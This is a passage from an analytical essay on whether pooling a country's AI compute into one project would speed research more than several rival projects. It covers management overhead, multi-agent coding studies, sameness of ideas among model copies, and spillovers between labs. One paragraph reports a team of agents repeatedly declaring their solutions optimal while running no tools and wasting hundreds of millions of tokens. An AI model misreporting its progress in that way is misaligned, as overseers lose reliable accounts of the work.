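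Suppose each manager supervises five people. A merged project with five times the staff then needs exactly one more level. If 90 percent of the intended work survives each level, a full merger makes research 3.0 times as fast instead of 3.3. (The labour exponent may already include some of this loss, so 3.0 could be too low.)

Conflicting interests add to the problem. The head of a department may care more about its budget than about the project, and owners find this harder to notice in a large firm than in a small one.

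On the same assumption, a project with 20 million AI researchers would have about ten levels of management, and one with 100 million about eleven. So pooling adds one level whether the staff are people or copies. The claim requires only that copies lose less work at the extra level than people do, even if 100 million copies are no easier to organise than 5,000 people. If 80 percent of the intended work survived each level among people and 95 percent among copies, automation would raise the speed ratio for a full merger from 2.7 to 3.2.

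### What copying removes

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that AI firms would escape nearly all of these costs. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would review every change to the company's code, and a central AI would absorb whatever they learned. The copies would also exchange internal representations directly instead of putting them into words, which Patel expects to end almost all miscommunication. The firm could copy whole teams that had worked well together, which no human company can do. Patel is only 25 percent confident that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

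The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar argument about computer emulations of human brains in *The Age of Em* (2016). An employer could train one emulated worker and copy the result, and copies of the same person would have good reason to trust each other.

Copies of an expert model need little further training, since they all have the same skills. But each agent still has to find out what the project is doing. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Each new session started with no memory of earlier work and spent significant time getting oriented, so Carlini told the agents to keep extensive notes. Together they read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. Agents have to catch up in a project of any size, and a project with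 five times the agents has five times the compute for it. The compute each agent needs to catch up rises with the size of the project only if the notes get longer as more agents contribute.

Staff turnover also stops being a problem. Trammell points out that AI researchers presumably won't leave to start competing companies. Replacing current agents even seems to help. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* reports that agents in a team improved their results by only 1.4 percent when they continued their old sessions for another 30 proposals each. On one programming problem, a team that periodically forgot its history finished 15 percent ahead of agents working separately.

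Patel also expects conflicts of interest between employees to disappear, since copies of one AI wouldn't compete for promotion. But agents can fail to do what their developers want without having interests of their own. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that made its last improvement to a program after using 231 million tokens, then wasted almost 770 million more. The agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and in 98 percent of the last 1,500 sessions they didn't run a single tool. Patel does expect a wider gap in knowledge between AI workers, who would know everything about the firm, and its shareholders, who would know almost nothing. Owners who couldn't trust their AI workforce might slow it down with checks, whether the compute was pooled in one project or split between several.

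Copying helps least with communication. Agents today mostly exchange text, and a model can process only a limited amount at once. An agent that has worked on a problem for hours must therefore summarise what it knows in a message, much as a manager does. Exchanging internal representations directly might lose less information, but Patel's case for this is speculative, and he notes that having to put things into words can help an agent work out what matters.

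### Small teams in controlled tests

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the other three, the agents debated each other, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both. A team had the same total budget as a single agent, so each member could take fewer steps.

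| Task | Worst team design, compared with one agent | Best team design, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks with many tools | −11% | +6% |
| Running commands on a computer | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at operations. But making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, and a team created unnecessary jobs, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see. Across all the tasks and designs, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average.

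The number of turns the agents took rose quickly with team size. A single agent needed about seven turns on average, and a team with a coordinator needed 28. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns rise with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, close to the second power in Brooks's formula. They extrapolated to about 157 turns for ten agents. But the curve averages over very different designs. Three agents took 11 turns when they worked separately and 26 when they debated, so the way a team communicates may matter as much as its size.

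Communication helped when agents used it to check each other's work. These teams made 23 percent fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams whose agents worked separately made slightly more. The best-supported finding is that teams rarely help once a single agent succeeds at a task more than about 45 percent of the time.

The fixed budget seriously limits what this study can show about pooling. Larger teams in the study had less compute per agent, whereas a pooled project has more agents because it has more compute. The largest teams also had only nine agents, while pooled and split projects would both use millions. The results are better evidence about which tasks divide well than about what a project loses when it grows fivefold.

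In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) used up to 32 agents to build eight web applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell up to about eight agents, then rose. This looks like Brooks's law, but token use doesn't measure speed or quality, and the count doesn't separate communication between agents from writing code. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests a better test, borrowed from the study of firms, that compares how much an extra agent adds to performance with how much it costs.

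Brooks had proposed organising programmers like a surgical team, in which specialists support one lead, and Wu and colleagues also tried this with agents. All the specialists reported to a coordinator, which kept down the number of links between agents, but the team was still slower than both systems it was compared with. It completed 84 percent of the required functions, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, an existing multi-agent system, but it used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long. Against Anthropic's Claude Code, a standard coding agent, it completed 86 percent to Claude Code's 82 and took a third longer.

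### Whether agents need a manager

Wang and colleagues found that teams of agents did worse under a manager. In their ordinary teams, agents chose their own work and posted findings on a shared forum. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a new best solution within ten minutes of it appearing. When the researchers replaced the forum with an agent that assigned all the work and collected the reports, teams did worse than the ordinary ones, and even worse than agents working alone, on the three tasks they report. On a hydrogeology task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average ordinary team scored 76.5. Workers in the managed teams had to wait for the manager and couldn't learn from each other directly.

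Zhang and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. In their system, an agent called the Advisor decides what each worker should try next. When they let workers choose their own tasks instead, progress over the next 100 million tokens fell by between 11 and 84 percent, and workers repeatedly built the same feature. The Advisor used less than 0.6 percent of the tokens and at most 2.3 percent of the cost. Workers also did better when they couldn't see each other's work. In a single long run on making a program faster, workers that could read the full record ended with a program about 20 percent slower than the usual result.

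The difference might come from how much work depended on the manager. In Zhang and colleagues' system, ordinary software kept the records and prepared a summary for the Advisor, and workers ran several experiments on each assignment before they needed another. Findings reached other workers only through the manager in both systems, so that restriction can't explain the difference. The two studies also used different models and mostly different tasks.

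*AReaL-RSI* (2026) gives another reason to think that the design matters more than whether agents communicate. In seven comparisons that involved speeding up code for AI chips, agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced code that took 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time to run than the code of agents exploring independently, and 1.3 to 33.9 percent less than the code of agents that shared experience but had no roles. The two ranges imply that, in at least one comparison, sharing without roles produced slower code than not sharing.

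Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of workers while keeping the total number of tokens fixed, which comes close to the fivefold increase in the pooling example. On the task of making a program faster, three workers took 39 hours and 15 workers took 14.8, which is 2.6 times as fast, with almost identical results. On four large programming projects, going from three workers to 15 cut the average time by a factor of 2.7, but the final scores were lower on three of the four.

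For comparison, the exponents used earlier give a factor of 3.3, so these agents don't seem to lose less from growth than that calculation assumes. The comparison is loose, however. Most settings were run only once, and 15 workers used tokens only about 2.6 times as fast as three, so each of the 15 was probably waiting much of the time. A better system could reduce the waiting. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing the Advisor's job among several Advisors that each see part of the research, which would in effect add managers.

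### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Carlini's compiler is a larger project than most of these tests. The 16 agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

The agents had no manager. An agent claimed a task by creating a small file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, the system made the second choose another. Agents often changed the same code at the same time, but they could usually combine the changes themselves. Some had permanent jobs, such as removing duplicated code or writing documentation.

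This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the core of Linux, which was a single enormous task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no more use than one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler known to work. A new test program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the files that Claude's compiler had handled. Each agent could then look for bugs in a different set of files. This is an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, because a better testing method turned one task into many without any change to the agents.

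Even then, some pairs of files failed together although each worked separately, and finding these pairs required another technique. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini tightened the automatic tests, but he still couldn't remove some of the compiler's limitations. He thinks the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. A team of 160 agents might therefore have got stuck at the same point.

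### What research would add

AI research has much in common with these projects. Agents write code, run it, measure the result and try again, and several may want to change the same program. Much of the work of making training cheaper is like this, and the agents in these studies are already quite good at it.

But Carlini's agents were building something that already existed, with a finished version to check against. In a review relayed in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, compared the result to a "competent textbook implementation" rather than an experimental research compiler. He also thought that design becomes more important as AI takes over implementation. Design is closer to the part of research that the laboratories have automated least.

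Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used tasks that come with a program that can score an attempt, and both groups acknowledge this as a limitation. When a good result is hard to recognise, somebody has to spend time or compute deciding which claimed discoveries are real. More researchers make more claims, but they can also do more checking, so the work of checking grows roughly in proportion to the project and need not reduce its advantage.

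Checking can still take resources away from research. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) tested several ways of coordinating AI research agents on a limited budget. On one benchmark, choosing suitable agents as the work progressed gave the best results on average. On part of another, agreed responsibilities and checks gave the largest gain. According to the paper, messages and checks use up budget that could have gone to research, and agents sometimes diagnosed a problem without fixing it.

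Combining discoveries is harder to scale than checking them one by one. A research project could copy Carlini's method by adding a few changes at a time to a training recipe that already works, but each test would be a training run, which takes far longer than compiling a file. Changes can also interfere with each other, and the number of pairs that might conflict follows the same formula as Brooks's conversations. Ten changes form 45 pairs and 50 form 1,225, so a pooled project with 50 candidate changes instead of ten would have about 27 times as many pairs but only five times the chips to test them. In practice it would test changes in groups and look for conflicting pairs only when a group did badly, but finding the changes at fault would still get harder as the groups grew.

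### Dividing a pooled project into teams

A pooled project could split 100 million researchers into small teams. If they all talked to each other, they would form about 5 quadrillion pairs. In teams of ten, they would form 450 million pairs within teams, and each researcher would have nine teammates, however large the project was. Brooks's third cause therefore limits team size rather than project size.

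The teams still have to learn from each other, through either managers or a shared record. Managers reintroduce Williamson's loss, but the pooled project needs only about one more level of them than a split project, or less if an AI manager can supervise more than five others. A shared record avoids the extra level but becomes harder to read as it grows, and the workers in Zhang and colleagues' paper did better without the full record.

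The project could also avoid the work of combining discoveries by giving each of five divisions 20 units and letting them work alone. Each division would then be about as fast as a split project. This would waste most of the benefit of pooling, but it means size alone doesn't have to make the pooled project slower than its smaller competitors. The project can test and combine as many of the divisions' discoveries as seems worthwhile.

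Companies made of people could do this too, and Williamson later asked why they don't grow forever. A large firm that left its divisions alone except when stepping in would help should always do at least as well as separate firms. He answered in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) that leaders can't credibly promise to step in only when it helps, and that staff have less reason to work hard when the parent firm can take the rewards. AI copies presumably don't need a share of the rewards, but if people still run the project, they may interfere as much as ever. Whether a government would interfere more than a company is a separate question.

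Copying might also weaken the objection that a merged organisation, unlike the fastest of five companies, hasn't been selected for its results. A pooled project could organise each of five divisions differently, see which made the most progress and copy its way of working to the other four. Five companies run by people can't copy each other nearly as exactly. One of five separate projects could run the same test among its own teams, but it would have a fifth of the compute for each design or have to test fewer designs.

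## Whether several projects explore more ideas than one

A pooled project could give its divisions different ways of working and copy the best one. It is less clear that it would have them pursue different research ideas. One argument for splitting the compute is that nobody knows in advance which approach to a hard problem will work, and that independent projects will choose different approaches while a single project will concentrate on the one its leaders prefer. On this argument, a country that splits its compute is more likely to have a project trying an approach that works, and should find the best approach sooner.

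### The value of trying several approaches

Suppose a problem has five possible approaches, each with an independent 20 percent chance of working. If five projects each try a different one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. If all five try the same approach, the chance is 20 percent, because an approach that doesn't work fails for everyone.

| Different approaches tried | Chance that at least one works |
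|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 5 | 67% |

This assumes that attempts fail because the approach is wrong. If they fail through bad luck, five attempts at one approach also have a 67 percent chance of producing a success. The calculation also assumes that the approaches fail independently. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that none of them can work, and that otherwise each has a 40 percent chance of working. Each approach still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the five works falls to 46 percent.

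Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, thought the case for the US Air Force developing competing designs side by side was clearest when it wanted a large technical advance, when it was very unsure which design was best, and when prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. According to RAND's summary, parallel work may be a very good strategy if early development removes much of the uncertainty. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that it is worth supporting more approaches when each one is less likely to succeed.

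But the Air Force in Nelson's analysis resembles a pooled project, since one organisation pays for several designs and then concentrates its money on the best. Suppose it takes four months to test an approach with 20 units of compute, and another 12 months to develop the one that works with the same compute. If five projects have 20 units each and test one approach each, the successful project finishes after 16 months, because the other four keep their compute. A pooled project can test all five approaches at once and then move all 100 units to the one that works. If that makes development 3.3 times as fast, it finishes after 7.6 months.

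So Nelson's analysis supports trying several approaches, but this doesn't require several organisations.

### Whether independent projects choose different approaches

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that the photographs are more promising, so each chemist sensibly chooses them. Nobody tries guesswork, and the community fails if guesswork was the only method that would have worked.

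In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds when n researchers use it is

p(n) = p · (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k describes how quickly extra researchers help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both work. The community then does best when the number of researchers using the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

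where N is the total number of researchers. For example, let p be 50 percent for the photographs and 30 percent for guesswork, with 100 chemists and k = 0.1. If all 100 use photographs, they have a 50 percent chance of success. If 53 use photographs and 47 use guesswork, the chance is 79 percent.

Selfish chemists come close to this division without anyone directing them. Suppose they care only about winning a prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. As more people choose photographs, each person's chance falls, until some do better by switching to guesswork. In the example, they settle at 63 and 37, which also gives a 79 percent chance of success.

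Real scientists have a similar incentive. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, discusses the custom of rewarding only the first person to make a discovery, however close the others were. Under that rule, a scientist who expects others to succeed first with the popular approach has a reason to try a different one.

The chemists who all chose photographs were also independent, so the variety comes from the prize rather than from independence alone. AI companies probably face a weaker version of this incentive, since a company that finishes second with the same approach can still sell its model.

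Companies also know about many of the same approaches. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin observe that many ways of attacking a problem are public knowledge, even in applied research. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* adds that uncertainty justifies some duplication, but competing firms may do too much of it. If five projects each choose one of the five approaches at random, they cover 3.4 of them on average, and at least one project succeeds 52 percent of the time. That falls to 20 percent if they all rank the approaches the same way and choose the top one.

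Kitcher also considers methods that make little progress until enough people work on them. One chemist who switches to such a method achieves almost nothing, so everybody may stay with the popular one. He suggests that laboratory directors can solve this by moving a whole group at once. The directors of a country's five large projects can do this too, unless an approach needs more than a fifth of the chips. Suppose each approach needs 30 units to have its 20 percent chance. Then no split project can try even one approach, while the pooled project can try three and has a 49 percent chance that at least one works.

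### What would stop a pooled project from trying all five

Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who decides what every scientist works on, and so can choose the best division of labour without relying on a prize. The leaders of a pooled project could do the same, and they would know which approaches each team was already trying.

Kitcher's monarch, however, judges every theory's merits perfectly. Real leaders make mistakes, and they would have to fund work they expected to fail to keep five approaches going. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway, and the theory turned out to be right. A single director of geological research might well have ended that work.

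With several projects, an unpopular approach gets tried if just one director believes in it. If each of five directors independently has a 20 percent chance of backing it, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent. But directors who read the same papers and hire from one another are not fully independent. The head of a pooled project could also give division leaders their own budgets and let them disagree, but could take those budgets back when money was short.

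A pooled project might also settle on one approach because everybody sees the same results. In the model in Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), researchers choose between two treatments and test whichever they currently think is better. A run of unlucky results can make the better treatment look worse. If everyone sees those results, everyone may abandon that treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In some of Zollman's simulations, groups that shared fewer results were more likely to settle on the better treatment, but they took longer to agree.

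Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that the benefit of sharing less often disappears when the model's settings change. It shrinks, for example, when one treatment is clearly better or each researcher collects more data. Zollman (2025) himself now writes that there is no simple relationship between how connected a community is and how reliable its beliefs are.

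Experiments with AI agents also give mixed results. Agents that couldn't see each other's work did much worse than agents that could in Hambardzumyan and colleagues' experiments, but better in Zhang and colleagues'. If isolation helps, a single project can isolate some of its own teams.

### Whether copies of one model have the same ideas

When human organisations merge, they bring together people with different training and opinions. Once research is automated, a pooled project might use copies of a single model for all its researchers. Trammell calls the lack of variety among today's automated researchers a severe limitation, because copies of a model tend to have the same biases. He argues that a hundred copies of Einstein might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

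In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues report an experiment that supports him. They asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find a way to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods.

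In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies that all started from the same instructions soon concentrated on a few methods, such as having the strong model learn from its own answers. Their final score was almost three times the human one, which puts it a little below 0.7. Another team of nine, in which each copy received a different starting direction, scored 0.97. Each condition had only one team, so luck may explain part of the difference.

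The remedy took little effort, since each direction was short and vague, such as a suggestion to combine two known techniques. But people supplied the different directions, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) pointed out. A fully automated project would need its AI systems to think of them.

A larger study that August (Anthropic, 2026) found little benefit from variety. It used copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. The copies were at least as uniform as before. Of the methods they proposed for reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 98 percent used the same published technique. Of those for reducing power seeking, 95 percent trained the model on preferred and rejected answers. Yet teams with a broader range of ideas didn't do better. Thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea scored about the same as thirty runs without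 one, and giving five copies different human ideas didn't help either.

The agents may have lost little by starting with the same method because they could change course. On two of the ten problems, they moved to a different kind of training once it performed better. Variety may also matter less when good solutions are easy to find. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six AI research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. Always building on the best solution so far tended to work better when many changes led to improvements, and searching broadly when few did. Across all the tasks, agents with more varied solutions did not do significantly better. An earlier version, *FML-bench* (2025), suggested that broad exploration was more productive, but it covered only eight tasks.

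This matters for pooling compute because variety helps most clearly on problems where most approaches fail, and these experiments mostly used problems where agents could make steady progress.

### Whether rival models have different ideas

Splitting the compute helps only if the models in different projects differ from one another more than copies of one model do. According to Anthropic, the agents in the August study mostly converged on methods favoured in the research literature. Rival models are trained on much of the same literature, so they may converge on the same methods.

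*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. It measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical answers score 1 and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. For 79 percent of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from competing companies in different countries, scored 0.81. By this measure, adding a rival's model provides only slightly more variety than adding another copy of the same model.

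However, the measure has a serious weakness. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that two answers to the same request share a topic and a style even when their ideas differ, and find that such answers typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Two rival models with an average similarity of 0.71 could therefore have quite different ideas. Some of the effect remains, though, because pairs of answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas.

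Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model identify the idea in each answer, so this result doesn't depend on the similarity scale. They collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5 percent compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, and neither study compared the models with people, so the models may be no narrower than human writers. But if models' research ideas were as alike as their metaphors for time, five projects that relied on their models' first ideas would often choose the same approach.

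Models by different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible reasons. But a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so even unrelated forecasters would have correlated errors. More generally, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that conclusions about how alike models are can change drastically with the choice of what counts as normal agreement.

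There is less evidence on research ideas. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes a pilot study in which an AI generated a research direction for each of 24 researchers in three areas of AI. Merging near-duplicates left 22 distinct ideas, so the AI was far from converging on one idea. However, some of the variety came from giving it each researcher's background.

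None of these studies measures whether models from five companies would propose more distinct research approaches than five copies of one model. The companies' models might differ more in practice than on public tests, because each can read its own company's unpublished results.

### Making AI researchers differ

Trammell expects the lack of variety to be temporary. Developers can change an artificial neural network much more easily than a human brain, so he thinks further training should eventually make a team of AI researchers more varied than a human team of the same size.

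Asking models for originality has had limited success. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to avoid what most models would write. The most effective instructions cut the share of answers with the most common idea from 48 percent to about 35 percent, excluding answers that were hard to classify. But the number of different ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

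Rejecting unoriginal proposals worked better in the August study. Two additional agents could use a method only if another model judged it sufficiently novel. On a 100-point scale, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above the scores of the human researchers' ideas. The new methods did at least as well on the tests where the agents were trying to raise their scores. In separate audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A single model can apparently produce unusual ideas, but they are not reliably better.

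A pooled project could also use several models. If it took over the five companies and not just their chips, it would start with five different models and could keep developing all of them. Training five large models from scratch would leave less compute for its largest training run. The project could save most of that compute by training one base model and varying only the later stages of training, as Olmo 3's developers did with their two variants. But if models produce similar ideas mainly because of their early training data, varying the later stages may not make their ideas much more diverse.

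Automation therefore makes the exploration argument for splitting somewhat stronger if the pooled project runs copies of one model without directing them towards different approaches. But unless the split projects learn from each other, the pooled project would have to try very few approaches to fall behind the best of them. Suppose the country faces ten problems like the one in the first example, and each split project has time to try one approach to each. Together, the split projects solve 6.7 problems on average, but the most successful of them solves only about 3.5. A pooled project that tries all five approaches solves 6.7, and one that tries only two solves 3.6, about as many as the best split project.

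## Discoveries that pass from one project to another

If the five split projects in that last example told each other what they had found, each would end up with all 6.7 solutions, as many as the pooled project. Splitting the compute therefore holds projects back most when each has to discover everything itself, and much less when discoveries spread.

Set a split project's own research speed to 1, and let s be the share of each rival's discoveries that is both new to the project and reaches it. With N − 1 rivals, the project advances at a speed of 1 + s(N − 1). The pooled project advances at N^e, so

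speed ratio = N^e / (1 + s(N − 1))

The table uses the earlier exponents for a transfer of chips alone among five projects.

| Share of each rival's discoveries that is new and arrives (s) | Before automation (e = 0.43) | After automation (e = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.59 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The pooled project loses its advantage at an s of about 0.25 before automation and about 0.59 after it. If s stays the same, automation raises the ratio by a factor of about 1.7 in every row. Discoveries would have to spread much more freely after automation to cancel that increase, for example with s rising from 0.25 to 0.59.

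In a full merger, which moves staff as well as chips, the exponent is 0.75 both before and after automation. The ratio then changes only if s changes, so the claim holds if automation makes it harder to learn from rivals and fails if automation makes it easier.

The lower rows of the table imply that five projects that share their discoveries outpace a single project with the same total compute. This result depends on the assumption that crowding happens inside projects, so splitting the compute avoids it. A single project could also avoid some crowding by dividing itself into teams.

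If the crowding instead comes from everyone in the field pursuing the same ideas, rivals mostly find the same things. After automation, the five projects together would make only 3.3 times as many different discoveries as one of them alone, which is as many as the pooled project would make. Even if they shared everything, s could not exceed 0.59, and the ratio could not fall below 1. If half of all discoveries spread between projects, s would be 0.29 and the pooled project would still be 1.5 times as fast.

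### Projects that amplify each other's progress

The formula treats a rival's discovery as a fixed bonus. But a discovery that improves a project's AI researchers leads to further discoveries, and some of those may reach the rival that made the original one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this loop. For a single developer, AI capability x grows at

dx/dt = b · f(x) · e^Φ

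Here b is the baseline speed of research, which rises with chips, staff and money, and f(x) falls as the easy improvements run out. The last factor is AI's contribution to its own improvement. Φ depends on capability at a slightly earlier time, because developers need time to turn an improvement into a working model and use it for research. This delay, τ, is the length of the development cycle.

A small gain in capability could raise later research productivity by an amount a, but only a fraction c of this survives testing, training and deployment. Meanwhile, further improvements become harder to find at a rate h. Burtsev combines these into a reproduction number,

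R = c · a / h

As with an infectious disease, the effects of a small gain grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If AI systems did all the research and none of the gain was lost along the way, R would equal r, the returns to research effort.

Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related threshold. They estimate that today's feedback is 9 percent per index point and that 15 percent is needed to reach the threshold, which corresponds to an R of roughly 0.6.

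Adding chips or staff raises b and speeds up progress, but in the basic model it doesn't change R. A project can therefore advance quickly without amplifying its own gains, and it can cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration. R also falls as the remaining improvements get harder, so a period of amplification eventually ends unless a breakthrough makes new improvements possible.

For several developers, Burtsev arranges the gains in a matrix. The diagonal entries are the developers' own reproduction numbers. Each other entry measures how much one developer's gain adds to another's research, relative to how quickly the receiving developer's research gets harder. The reproduction number of the whole network is the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

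Suppose two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each unit of progress at one also produces 0.3 units at the other in the next round. If both gain one unit, each gains 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 units in the next round. Their gains grow from round to round, although they would shrink if either developer worked alone.

If five equal developers are each at 0.6, each would need to add only slightly more than 0.1 to each of the others for the network to pass the threshold. But the 0.6 is partly based on industry-wide rates of progress, which already include what companies have learned from one another, so the network as a whole may be at only 0.6.

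### Three invented networks

Burtsev simulates three networks and measures capability on a scale from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of current research methods. He places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability, at 0.8. The table shows when the first developer reaches each threshold.

| Network | Research effort | Delay | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
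|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

The leading closed laboratory has a reproduction number of exactly 1, its two rivals have numbers below 1, and few discoveries pass between the three. In the open ecosystem, all three developers have numbers below 1 but learn a lot from each other. In the global competition, every bloc's number is also below 1, but uneven exchange between the blocs raises the network's number to about 1.15.

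Every parameter is illustrative. Burtsev chose the baseline speed so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, loosely in line with expert surveys, and chose the strength of the feedback to produce different kinds of behaviour. The years in the table are therefore not estimates of how much openness would speed up AI.

The open developers also put in less research effort than the closed laboratories and have a longer delay, and none of them has a loop as strong as the leading laboratory's. Strong exchange more than makes up for these disadvantages, but Burtsev chose how strong the exchange would be. The open ecosystem is harder to compare with the global competition, because the global blocs put in more effort but have twice the delay and weaker exchange.

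None of the networks is a pooled project. A project that merged all the developers would have more research effort than any of them, and its teams could share everything. Burtsev's result therefore favours connected projects over isolated ones, but not several projects over one.

He also finds a limit that more chips may not raise. However fast research goes, a small gain can multiply by at most R in each development cycle of length τ, so its growth rate can't exceed ln(R)/τ. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. Five times as many chips wouldn't change this unless they raised R or shortened the cycle. A three-month cycle would allow about fivefold growth in a year.

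### How discoveries travel now

Companies learn from each other's papers, open models and products, from gossip, and from people who change jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that just knowing something works can be enough, because rivals then put their effort into reproducing it.

A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's version scored about 80 percent on a standard measure, compared with 90 percent for the original. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors followed within months, some using several times less compute. Epoch AI also relays a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

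Researchers who change employers take with them know-how that never appears in papers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may protect specific information but don't stop general expertise from moving with researchers. A lot of expertise can move at once. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the founding group of the company Thinking Machines Lab included OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and several of the people who had led the later stages of training for GPT-4o, then arguably OpenAI's most capable model.

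Using patent data, Baslandze and Vardishvili (2025) find that established companies innovate less for a while after inventors leave to found their own firms. Those firms do better than other new firms and are an important source of productivity growth. The formula leaves out the slowdown at the original company, so it may overstate how much a group of rivals gains from exchanging staff.

A company can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, far more than the roughly 4 billion that were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models. On a difficult science test, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5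 billion scored 33.8 percent.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company match a leading model with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. But the company gains an ability without learning how its rival achieved it, so distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking. Five equally advanced projects would probably learn less from each other this way than a distant follower would learn from a leader.

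### How far behind the followers are

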